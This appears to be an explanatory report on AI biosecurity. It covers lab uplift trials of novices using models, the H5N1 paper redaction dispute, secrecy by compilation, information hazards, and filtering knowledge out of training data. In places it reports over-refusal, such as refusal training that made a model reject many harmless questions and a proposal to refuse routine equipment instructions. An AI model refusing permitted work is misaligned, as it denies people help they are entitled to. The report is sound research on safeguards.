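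A wrong detail may also set a beginner back more than a missing one. A beginner can notice that a recipe gives no oven temperature, but one who is told to use rice flour has no obvious reason to check, and may blame the yeast or the oven when the bread turns out flat. The trial can't show how often wrong details misled people this way, but it would help explain why people with models started sooner but didn't finish more often.

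Such mistakes are also the part of the result most likely to be out of date, because the participants mainly used models from the first half of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

### What written help leaves out

The failure of the 17 people who chose workable pieces and a workable method is evidence of a different obstacle. Some may have run out of time or followed bad advice on another point. Others probably knew what to do but couldn't do it well enough. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, because delicate work depends on muscle memory and on knowing how things should look and feel. Similarly, someone who has never handled dough won't know when to stop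 kneading, even if the recipe correctly says to knead until the dough is smooth and elastic.

Consistent with this, participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey practical skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better than a written exchange. YouTube came ahead of every individual model, but the comparison isn't quite fair because votes for AI were split among several products, and the model group used AI more than any single website. Both groups could watch the same videos, so participants may have learned more from YouTube than from anything else without this adding to the difference between the groups.

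During the trial, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with models came to think less of them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the disappointment to the models rather than to task difficulty.

Still, tacit knowledge was less of a barrier than one might expect. In the internet group, 55% succeeded at cell culture without a teacher or an AI model, though people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Hong and colleagues describe this as much higher than they had anticipated, although the simulation they used to plan the trial assumed 53%. The result fits Revill and Jefferson's (2023) argument that information and communications technology has partly removed tacit knowledge as an obstacle.

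Novices can acquire some practical skill from videos and repeated attempts if they have eight weeks, a working laboratory and materials that someone else has bought. The trial left out buying supplies and setting up a laboratory, so it did not test whether models help with those tasks.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

An earlier, smaller study tried to separate practical skill from knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The paper uses the term "real uplift" only for cases where a model improves what an inexperienced person can do in a laboratory. Someone who can describe a procedure after talking to a model has gained knowledge but may still be unable to carry it out.

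Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

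After a second attempt, the totals were four people with o1 and three without. Laboratory tests confirmed the intended product for three people with o1 and two without. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. The researchers treat the numbers as secondary and think such studies should mainly describe how people use a model and where they go wrong.

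Their observations are more useful for locating help. In earlier sessions, volunteers had used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The error is clearly in a single passage, and the researchers report that it caused substantial confusion. But a reader could not detect it from the transcript alone, because that requires seeing the equipment.

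The o1 model seemed to solve this problem, but participants reported that its answers were often too detailed and that searching through them slowed the work down. Each sentence in such an answer might be correct and relevant, and an annotator might reasonably mark many of them as help, even though deleting half of the answer could make it more useful.

The researchers suggest that models might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. This safeguard would target a particular kind of passage that a guard could recognise fairly easily. But it would also hinder every student learning to use the same equipment, and it would do little where the manufacturer has put a demonstration online.

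They also recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In the pilot, five of the six failed first attempts broke down on the second day, so a search for the missing help would start there. A segment is still much larger than a passage, because a participant may consult dozens of paragraphs in a day.

### Why no passage can take the credit

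Neither trial can show which words helped. Active Site randomly chose who had access to models, so that the two groups would be alike in other respects. A difference between them can then be attributed to access as a whole, which includes the models' correct and incorrect answers, any confidence people gained from having an assistant, and the time they spent typing questions instead of watching videos.

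Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day over about 37 sessions, or roughly 850 prompts each. Because each person was randomly assigned only once, the trial can't separate the effects of 850 answers, let alone the sentences in them. To show that "230 degrees" in a bread recipe helped beginners bake a successful loaf, researchers would have to compare similar beginners who received the same recipe with and without the temperature.

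The saved conversations don't fill this gap, because participants chose what to ask. Someone who asked about oven temperatures and then baked a good loaf may have been a more careful baker to begin with. In the trial, people who used the models more weren't clearly more successful at cell culture, and neither were people who uploaded more pictures. The extra answers may still have helped, since struggling participants may have asked for more of them.

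The notebook analysis of cloning comes closer, because it identifies one decision that many people got wrong. But a notebook records which pieces someone used, not necessarily why they used them. The counts also cover only the group with models, so they can't show whether people with the internet alone made the same choice better or worse.

### Novices or trained people?

Critics of the Active Site trial object that it studied the wrong people. They argue that someone with a few years of biology can ask a model precise questions and recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before a novice does. Trained people may therefore have had dangerous help for years by the time a trial finds that novices succeed. The critics add that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science.

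One reply is that there are far more novices. The United States has perhaps 1,500 people for every one with a biology doctorate. If the wish to cause mass harm were equally common in both groups, novices would be the larger threat unless a trained person were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed. Trained people might have that large an advantage while a novice's chance of completing a whole project is close to zero, but they would lose it if models raised that chance even slightly.

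The critics answer that this is a reason to study both groups, starting with trained people, whose results would give an earlier warning. The two sides disagree more about what a trial is for than about biology. A trial of novices tests whether models have made a dangerous activity possible for a very large number of people, while a trial of biologists tests whether models are removing the last obstacles for the small number who are already close to being able to do it.

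The choice of participants also affects which parts of an answer appear to help. Most novices in the Active Site trial needed an outline, a list of materials, correct choices and practice, whereas a trained biologist may lack only one specification. If critical details matter most to people with training, a trial of novices will tend to understate how much of the danger can come from a few words.

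Hong and colleagues checked whether earlier experience changed the effect of having a model and found no sign that it did. But they had excluded anyone with much experience, and 84% of participants scored in the bottom third of the study's experience scale, so we can't infer from this how biologists would have done.

There seems to be no published controlled laboratory trial of trained biologists. METR expects such trials to be substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Experts also differ so much that two small groups may not be comparable. One proposed solution is to have each participant do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, with half the participants using the model first.

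Repeating the novice trial would be easier. It cost $1.9 million, and METR says most of that went to things like recruitment, which don't depend on how many models are tested. Righetti proposes running such a trial about twice a year, because four new frontier models came out while this one was running.

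## Is dual-use information dangerous piece by piece or in combination?

Governments and scientific journals had to decide which parts of a document to withhold long before anyone tested language models on novices. They have treated information as dangerous both piece by piece and in combination. In 2011, a US advisory board tried to make two scientific papers safe by removing the details. US secrecy rules also allow officials to classify a collection of facts even if every fact in it is public.

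### Two papers without their details

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might come to spread among mammals. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both, reported in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) that the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the "methodological and other details" that would let someone repeat the work to do harm.

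The board assumed that health officials needed only the warning in the conclusions, while someone planning an attack would need the details. A paper could therefore report that something can be done without explaining how.

Members of the board explained their advice in *Science* in January 2012, in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They unanimously judged that the harm from full publication would exceed the benefits, and they called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. The published versions would have given the basic result "without methods or details", so the dangerous pieces were whole sections and sets of data rather than a few phrases.

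The Department of Health and Human Services endorsed the advice and passed it on, but had no authority over either journal. Both delayed publication voluntarily.

### Why redaction was hard to run

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including some of the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. Some of them pointed out that a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out what was missing, because the research had used no new methods.

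That objection is serious, but it applies only to readers who are already experts. Someone with no laboratory skills couldn't use the details even if the journals printed them. Redaction can make a difference only for people in between, who could follow a method but couldn't have worked it out themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) raises the same concern, that publication might allow people to repeat experiments they lacked the skill to do first. How much a redaction achieves therefore depends on how many such people there are, which can't be determined from the papers.

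The details also had legitimate users. Laboratories that monitor bird flu wanted to know what to look for, so the government promised a secure way to give them the missing parts. The Congressional Research Service lists what that would have required:

- criteria for deciding which information was sensitive enough to restrict
- an organisation to store it and control it
- a way to assess applicants, including researchers who didn't need it yet
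- penalties for passing it on
- arrangements for sending it across borders

The law made this harder. US export controls exempt "fundamental research", but research loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. A grant that included such a review could therefore bring the work under export controls. Under those controls, telling a foreign colleague about the work counts as an export, even if the colleague is in the next office. Restricting the results could also have caused a diplomatic problem. Under a 2011 agreement, countries share samples of flu viruses and expect to share the benefits of the research, and some might have stopped sending samples.

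The Geneva group agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because health agencies urgently needed the information. The Department of Health and Human Services eventually concluded that selective access was not viable either. *Nature*'s editors went further and ruled out redacting key details, or limiting them to chosen readers, in any future paper. The editors of *Science* still supported an international system for giving sensitive results to people who needed them.

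So the episode shows that nobody could build such a system in a few months for two papers that were nearly in print, but not that building one is impossible. The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal money might overcome the obstacles, and noted that the government already vets researchers who want to handle certain pathogens.

### Eighteen experts and one text

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. By then both groups had revised their papers, and the members had received a classified briefing and unpublished information about the virus in the field. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

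The twelve thought the revised papers were not "immediately enabling", meaning nobody could use them to do harm in the near term. They also expected the data to help with surveillance and vaccine planning, and feared that withholding it would damage the international cooperation this work depends on.

The six thought Fouchier's paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that the benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance couldn't detect a dangerous strain quickly enough. They also thought that focusing too much on these laboratory findings might distract health agencies from different changes that occur in nature.

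Both sides were applying the same test to the same text. They mostly disagreed about whether the text met it. With 12 votes against 6, the chance that two members picked at random would agree is

$$\frac{\binom{12}{2} + \binom{6}{2}}{\binom{18}{2}} = \frac{66 + 15}{153} \approx 0.53.$$

With the vote split twelve to six, two members picked at random would agree about 53% of the time, barely better than chance, though these specialists had read the whole paper and questioned its authors. The vote was about publication, so it also reflects how members weighed the benefits. But the majority and the minority also reached opposite conclusions on the narrower question of whether the text was enabling. Nobody asked the members to mark the enabling sentences, but the six could hardly have marked the same ones as the twelve.

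The majority attached the condition that Fouchier's paper not include certain additional information, because including it might open the paper to direct misuse. The sentences the majority cleared were therefore acceptable partly because that information was absent. Adding it would have made those sentences more dangerous without changing their wording. The vote that settled the dispute depended on what the details revealed in combination, although people usually remember the dispute as an attempt to cut out dangerous details.

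The reversal is hard to interpret as a judgment on redaction, because both the text and the evidence had changed since the first review, and the board didn't say how much weight it gave to each change. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of the dissenters wrote to NIH that a flawed process had produced flawed decisions.

A policy issued that same month moved the decision earlier by requiring federal agencies to review whole research projects for results that someone could misuse, before there was any text to redact. NIH reviewed 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and toxins, and designated 10 of them as a concern. An agency could still ask researchers to redact a paper, but only if other measures fell short.

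### Harmless items, classified together

Secrecy rules normally work piece by piece. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Markings*, which sets out how US officials label classified documents, each portion of a document gets its own mark. A portion is ordinarily a paragraph. The marks are (U) for unclassified, (C) for confidential, (S) for secret and (TS) for top secret. The document as a whole takes the highest mark of any portion:

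$$L(\text{document}) = \max(L_1, L_2, \ldots, L_n),$$

where $L_i$ is the level of the *i*-th portion. Each mark must reflect only what is in that portion. This is the opposite of the inheritance rule in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, where everything after the onset gets the same label however innocent it is.

If only a small part of a document is secret, officials are supposed to move it to a classified addendum where practicable, so that the rest can circulate. The biosecurity board wanted essentially the same arrangement for the influenza papers. This arrangement works for government documents because vetted readers, secure storage and penalties already exist.

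The exception is in section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the order that those regulations put into practice. Officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship" that passes two tests:

1. The relationship itself meets the ordinary standards for classification.
2. The individual items don't already reveal it.

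The ordinary standards for classifying information are fairly demanding. The government must own or control the information, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans or weapons of mass destruction. An official with the right authority must also expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

Suppose a bakery's business plans were a state secret. The bakery has rented the shop next door, ordered a second oven and advertised for a pastry cook, and all three facts are public. A memo that lists them together reveals that the bakery is about to sell pastries, which no single fact reveals. An official could mark each line (U) and stamp the memo secret. The formula above would then fail, because the document would have a higher classification than any of its parts.

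A memo listing the opening hours of the bakery's three branches is also a compilation, and it saves a customer three phone calls, but it fails the test because it reveals nothing beyond its entries. Uplift is a broader idea, since a complete list of facts helps a beginner who would otherwise spend a week gathering them. A compilation could therefore give a lot of uplift without revealing any new relationship in the order's sense.

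The bread recipe is more like the first memo. Its ingredients, rising time and oven temperature each appear in thousands of places, and the recipe adds which ones go together and in what order.

A set of unclassified paragraphs marked secret would confuse anyone who had to handle it, so the regulations require clear instructions, attached to the compilation, on when the portions make up a classified whole and when they don't. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.45* (2025), a manual for the officials who make these decisions, instructs them to record each compilation decision in a classification guide, so that whoever writes the next document doesn't have to work it out again. If an item's classification level depends on what accompanies it, the guide has to list the item separately for each level. For example, an oven temperature might have one entry for the number alone and another for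 the number next to a dough recipe.

The manual also says that an unclassified guide may itself need protection, because its entries, taken together, can point to critical information. A complete list of what needs protecting is useful to an adversary even if it contains no secrets.

### Where does a compilation end?

The reasoning behind section 1.7(e) is usually called the mosaic theory, which holds that facts of little value alone can become valuable in combination. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls this uncontroversial as a description of the world, but adds that people usually offer it as an argument in disputes over whether the government may withhold information.

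The theory reaches further in disputes over Freedom of Information Act requests than it does in section 1.7(e). An official who classifies a compilation has all the pieces and can state the relationship they reveal. An agency that refuses a request may have only one document, harmless on its own, and argue that an adversary might already hold the other pieces. The requester can't disprove that, and showing that the document is harmless doesn't help because the agency has already conceded it.

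David Pozen, then a law student, made this objection in 2005 in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. In the abstract, which Free Government Information reproduces, he calls the mosaic theory "essentially valid" but argues that agencies had applied it in unfalsifiable ways that invited abuse and overbreadth. He wanted judges to examine agencies' mosaic claims more closely.

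The arithmetic helps to explain why the theory has no natural stopping point. With *n* facts, the number of combinations of two or more is

$$2^n - n - 1.$$

Twenty facts can be combined in more than a million ways, too many for anyone to check. Officials can therefore never rule out every combination before releasing a fact, and those who want to withhold it can nearly always imagine one in which it matters.

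The executive order sets some limits on classification. The official has to describe the damage, and must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need. People with authorised access can challenge a decision and appeal to a panel. However, the clause about doubt creates no rights that a court could enforce, and the order doesn't limit how many items a compilation may contain or how widely scattered they may be.

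In practice, the regulations apply to each document separately. Officials mark a web page based on its own content, regardless of what the linked pages contain. A saved chat gets an overall mark that covers the whole discussion, with separate marks on its portions. These boundaries are sensible for administration, but a reader can combine information from two pages as easily as from two paragraphs. A language model can also spread dangerous help over several answers that are each harmless alone.

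### Data, ideas and attention

Both precedents treat dangerous information as something that a document contains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), makes finer distinctions. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He then sorts these hazards in several ways, one of which is by the form in which the information travels. Three of those forms bear on whether anyone could mark the dangerous part:

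| Hazard | What creates the risk | If baking were dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Data | a specific detail, such as a blueprint or a sequence | "230 degrees" |
| Idea | a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out | dough can rise before baking |
| Attention | a pointer to something people could already find | a public warning that bread is the thing to worry about |

Data hazards are the easiest to mark because a number or a sequence has a clear start and end in the text. An idea is harder to mark because a writer can express it in many ways, and a reader can often infer it from the text that remains after a deletion. For example, if a recipe calls for yeast and a large bowl, and leaves two hours between mixing and baking, a reader can tell that the dough needs to rise even if the word "rise" is deleted.

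Attention hazards may involve no new information. Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do harm has an enormous number of options, most of them poor, and that a hint about which ones experts fear shortens the search. Deleting words doesn't remove that hint, and may strengthen it if readers can see the gap.

In these terms, the biosecurity board wanted in 2011 to release an idea, that the virus could change in a certain way, and withhold the data. It couldn't have withheld the idea as well, because the idea was the warning. Meanwhile, the public argument drew worldwide attention to two papers that only a small circle had read. The six dissenters feared that health agencies would turn their attention to the wrong place.

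Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett and colleagues applied this thinking to biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), with the influenza papers as one of their cases. They recommend trying to foresee hazardous results before anyone does the work, and considering how much the information would help people with good and bad intentions. Researchers should then disclose it in whatever way most favors people with good intentions over those with bad ones. On this approach, they should publish even an alarming detail if every defender needs it and every attacker already has it, but withhold a dull one that only attackers lack.

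Another of their cases is a toxin whose discoverers published their findings in 2013 without its genetic sequence, because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. The case was nearly ideal for redaction, since a sequence is a single block of data and the rest of a paper makes sense without it. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin did work, which removed the main reason for secrecy even though the sequence hadn't changed. A "dangerous" label depends on facts about the world, such as which treatments exist, so it can go out of date even if it was reasonable at first.

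More recent proposals restrict larger units. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a 2026 article in *Science*, proposes "Biosecurity Data Levels", named after laboratory biosafety levels. The levels would sort pathogen data by how much training on it could contribute to dangerous abilities in AI models. Most biological data would stay open, and controls would apply to a narrow range at the top.

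The unit here is a body of data of a particular kind, not a sentence or a single measurement. This makes sense because a model learns patterns from many examples, so a single record would rarely matter. The proposal therefore assumes that the danger lies in combination, but it partly avoids the mosaic problem by naming in advance which kinds of collection count. It also concerns a different reader from the one in the influenza dispute, a model being trained rather than a person. A table of measurements might be valuable for training a model but useless to a novice, while a clear paragraph of instructions might help the novice but add nothing to the training.

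### Marking the recipe

If a bread recipe were a national security matter, an official who thought that only the whole was dangerous might mark it like this:

A document can be secret even when each line in it is unclassified. If a bread recipe were classified this way, the lines "Mix flour, water, salt and yeast," "Let the dough rise two hours," and "Bake it at 230 degrees for thirty-five minutes" would each be marked (U), for unclassified, but the recipe as a whole would be marked SECRET.

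The example has a label for each passage, another for the whole, and a note explaining why they differ. Datasets for training guards rarely allow for such a case. Li and colleagues kept a harmful answer in FineHarm only if a model had marked at least one of its sentences as harmful. That filter enforces the usual rule that a document is never worse than its worst part, so it would remove an answer marked like the recipe above, which is harmful as a whole but has no harmful sentence. Some of the harmful answers it removed may have been dangerous only in combination, although in others the model may have missed a harmful sentence.

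An onset label works better for a compilation, because it can mark the point where the set becomes complete. In the recipe, that would be somewhere in the last line. If the model gave the baking instructions first and the ingredients last, the onset would fall among the ingredients instead. The label would correctly signal when to stop in both cases, but it would be a misleading guide to which facts are dangerous, because any of the three lines can complete the set.

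The influenza dispute has a different implication, about whether deleting a passage makes the rest safe. Anyone who labels a passage this way is predicting that readers can't restore it, but in Geneva the people best placed to judge thought that many scientists could restore everything. The twelve members who voted to publish relied on knowing what Fouchier's paper left out, which labels on its existing sentences could not have recorded.

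Bostrom's categories suggest that span labels should work best for data hazards. In the toxin paper, for example, the dangerous part had clear boundaries. A label for an idea hazard would have to cover every passage from which a reader could infer the idea, which may be most of the answer. For an attention hazard, it often makes sense to label the decision to discuss the subject at all, and a whole-answer label already does that.

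## Can unwanted knowledge be filtered out of training data word by word?

A language model learns from billions of words of training text. Developers who don't want it to know a subject can remove that subject from the text, and researchers have recently tried doing this one word at a time. They try to label the words that would teach a model the subject, then check the labels by training a model without those words and seeing what it fails to learn. Guard models learn from similar labels, but those are meant to mark the words in an answer that help the reader.

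If baking were the unwanted subject, a developer would mark the words about baking throughout the training data, including those in cookbooks, novels and histories of wheat. A model trained on the remaining words should know little about bread but still know as much about beer as any other model.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried filtering medical knowledge out of training data token by token. They chose medicine because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous abilities, but the largest could answer some medical questions. They also checked whether the filtering harmed the models' knowledge of biology, which shares much of its vocabulary with medicine. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medical, but not psychiatry, epidemiology or childcare.

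### Labels from inside a model

Rathi and Radford filtered tokens because medical text is scattered across documents. Their classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the training documents. Their filter for whole documents flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those were medical. Dropping whole documents therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical sentences in the others. A model can learn from such leftovers. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

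The labels came from inside another model, Google's Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. One language model wrote a description of each feature and another picked out the medical ones. After a check on the descriptions, 600 features remained. Rathi and Radford then labelled tokens in two steps:

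1. A token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features respond to it very strongly (four standard deviations above average).
2. A token next to a medical one also counts if any of the features responds to it at all. This step repeats until the label stops spreading.

The second step is meant to mark phrases as well as keywords. In "insert the catheter", for example, it should mark all three words. In the bread recipe, "dough" might qualify by itself, and the label might then spread to "Let the" before it and "rise two hours" after it. That would come closer to marking an instruction than FineHarm's grammar rule, which never labels "the". But the result depends on the thresholds, which Rathi and Radford chose mostly by inspection.

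Running Gemma over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used it to label only a sample, then trained a less compute-intensive classifier to reproduce those labels. The classifier draws on two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because the words on either side of "virus" can show whether it belongs to medicine or computing. The final version disagreed with Gemma's labels on about 11% of tokens. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because Gemma's labels also contain errors.

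### Hiding a word or not learning from it

Training adjusts a model according to how wrong its guesses of the next token are. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of treating a marked token. With loss masking, the model still reads the token but learns nothing from guessing it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Suppose the classifier marks "230 degrees" in "Bake it at 230 degrees for thirty-five minutes." Under loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict "230 degrees", but the phrase stays in its input while it learns to predict "thirty-five minutes", so it may still learn something about ovens. Removal replaces the phrase with placeholders, which hides more but also makes the rest of the sentence harder to follow.

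One experiment compared token and document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters at many settings, removing from 3% to 50% of the tokens. When the two methods made models equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered model was better at predicting biology than the document-filtered one.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated part of this work on models of up to about a billion parameters. They measured how much less likely each model found the correct answers to medical and biology questions. Higher numbers mean more damage compared with an unfiltered model:

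| Parameters | Documents: medicine | Documents: biology | Tokens: medicine | Tokens: biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Token filtering did roughly twice as much damage as document filtering to both medicine and biology. At every model size, the ratio of medical damage to biology damage is nearly the same for the two methods (3.0 and 2.9 for the largest models). On these tests, token filtering looks stronger but not clearly more selective. Rathi and Radford compared the methods at equal medical damage, whereas the table shows one setting of each filter per model size, so these results don't refute theirs. Token filtering also removed no more text than document filtering here, and less in the three smaller models.

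### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford's most striking result is that token removal caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times in their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. For document filtering the figure was about 30. If a filtered model trained with computation $C_f$ predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a smaller amount $C_b$, the slowdown is

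$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

So an ordinary model could match the filtered one on medical text with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Larger models also got proportionally more text, which means that computation grew roughly with the square of model size. The equivalent ordinary model would then have about

$$\frac{1{,}816}{\sqrt{7{,}000}} \approx 22$$

million parameters, compared with about 330 million for document filtering. But the smallest model in the comparison had 61 million. The 7,000 therefore seems to come from extending the curve for ordinary models beyond the range that Rathi and Radford measured, so the exact number is less reliable than the large gap between the two methods.

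A 7,000-fold slowdown also doesn't mean that the model knows a seven-thousandth as much medicine, because a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls slowly as computation grows. Loss falls roughly as $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation and $\alpha$ is some small number, so filtering that slows learning by a factor of $S$ multiplies the loss by $S^{\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, a slowdown of 7,000 would raise the loss by 56% and a slowdown of 30 would raise it by 19%. That difference is still large, but much smaller than the difference between 7,000 and 30 suggests.

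The slowdown grew with model size because ordinary models kept learning medicine as they got larger, while models trained on filtered data learned much less. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend when they removed whole entries from the training data of models trained on protein sequences. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

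Loss is also a slightly unfair measure, because masking acts on it directly. They therefore asked their largest models questions as well. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. On everyday health questions, a language model judged the answers after token filtering to be correct far less often. (The paper puts the drop at tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.)

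When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal wrongly described a cold as a lack of heat, a sense of the word that the filter had left alone. It had learned what instructions look like without learning the medicine, so when asked whether lung cancer can be cured, it gave a step-by-step guide that recommended cleaning the lungs regularly and keeping them out of sunlight.

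### How much wrong labels matter

To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. If the classifier is right with probability *a* and a share *r* of its labels are flipped, the new error rate is

$$ar + (1-a)(1-r),$$

which adds the right labels that got flipped to the wrong ones that didn't. With *a* at 0.89, flipping one label in twenty raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, while further errors did progressively less additional damage.

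A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by marking more text. This removes nearly all of the unwanted subject along with much harmless material, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless part from what remains. In models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filters brought the results closer to the ideal as the models grew, but they also made the models worse at everything else.

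The labels can also be coarse. Rathi and Radford trained some token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, giving every token the label of the text around it. These classifiers were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, and the filters built on them were still effective, although they improved less with model size. A classifier can learn which words are medical without anyone marking them because a word like "catheter" appears mostly in medical text, while "the" appears everywhere.

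Missed examples are a more serious problem. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. Ordinary filtering quickly became less effective when even a few Spanish stories went unlabelled. Their alternative reserves some of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject, lets labelled examples change only those parameters, and deletes the reserved parameters after training. Unlabelled Spanish also tended to change the reserved parameters. When 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 965,000 tokens.

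They also removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, which took about 5% more computation. Both models were tiny by current standards, with 64 million and 254 million parameters. Still, the result suggests that labels can be useful even if they don't cover every relevant passage, provided the training method lets the model sort the rest.

### Removing whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered whole documents rather than tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known experiment on a subject closer to the real concern. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats.

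The filter has up to two stages. First, a simple text search looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific papers. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. A trained classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to drop. If the filter were meant to remove knowledge of baking, the search might flag an article on brewing because it mentions yeast and flour, and the classifier could clear it.

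O'Brien and colleagues tried a strong filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the search caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training. A weaker filter used the classifier in a shorter final phase, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The main test was a set of multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% expected by chance, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions. They scored at chance in a version of the test where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

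These questions test factual knowledge, so failing them doesn't show that a model can't plan or troubleshoot. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they used an existing benchmark as their target instead of deciding for themselves which biology knowledge is acceptable. Their filters also removed a lot of text, which may have had effects that standard tests would miss. Filtering only affects what a model learns in training, and a filtered model could still answer questions about a relevant abstract when the researchers gave it the text.

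They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness. A fact may appear in only a few documents, while a model can be rude without knowing anything in particular. If they are right, how easy a passage is to mark is a poor predictor of how useful it is to filter. Annotators can often agree on which word is an insult, but removing toxic text has had mixed results. Scientific knowledge seems easier to filter, although nobody has shown that experts would mark the same words.

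### Marking instead of removing

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, kept the hazardous text and labelled it. Their method, Token Inoculation, trains an existing model further with a special token in front of hazardous sentences. The model learns to answer hazardous questions only when the token is present. The token is absent in normal use, so the model should refuse them.

In the largest Qwen model tested, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance (25%) because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Average accuracy on general questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the hazardous score further, to 1.9%, but general accuracy dropped to 47.9% because the model refused many harmless questions.

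The marks account for only part of the result. Lee and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in a score from 0 to 1, which was 0.831 with the best marking and 0.701 with no sentences marked in the further training. The best marking covered about 40% of sentences when the questions were multiple-choice and about 65% when the model had to write its own answers. In both cases, the share of sentences marked roughly matched how hazardous the questions used in training were. So the best marking depended on what the model was learning to do, even though the sentences were the same.

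The score used to choose which sentences to mark also depends on wording, because it compares each sentence with two lists of keywords, one about manipulating organisms and the other about clinical medicine. A sentence can resemble the manipulation list without giving usable instructions.

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the material. In an experiment with 24 training runs, the models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only hazardous questions. This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's results. Their model, which was trained with medical tokens removed, learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions.

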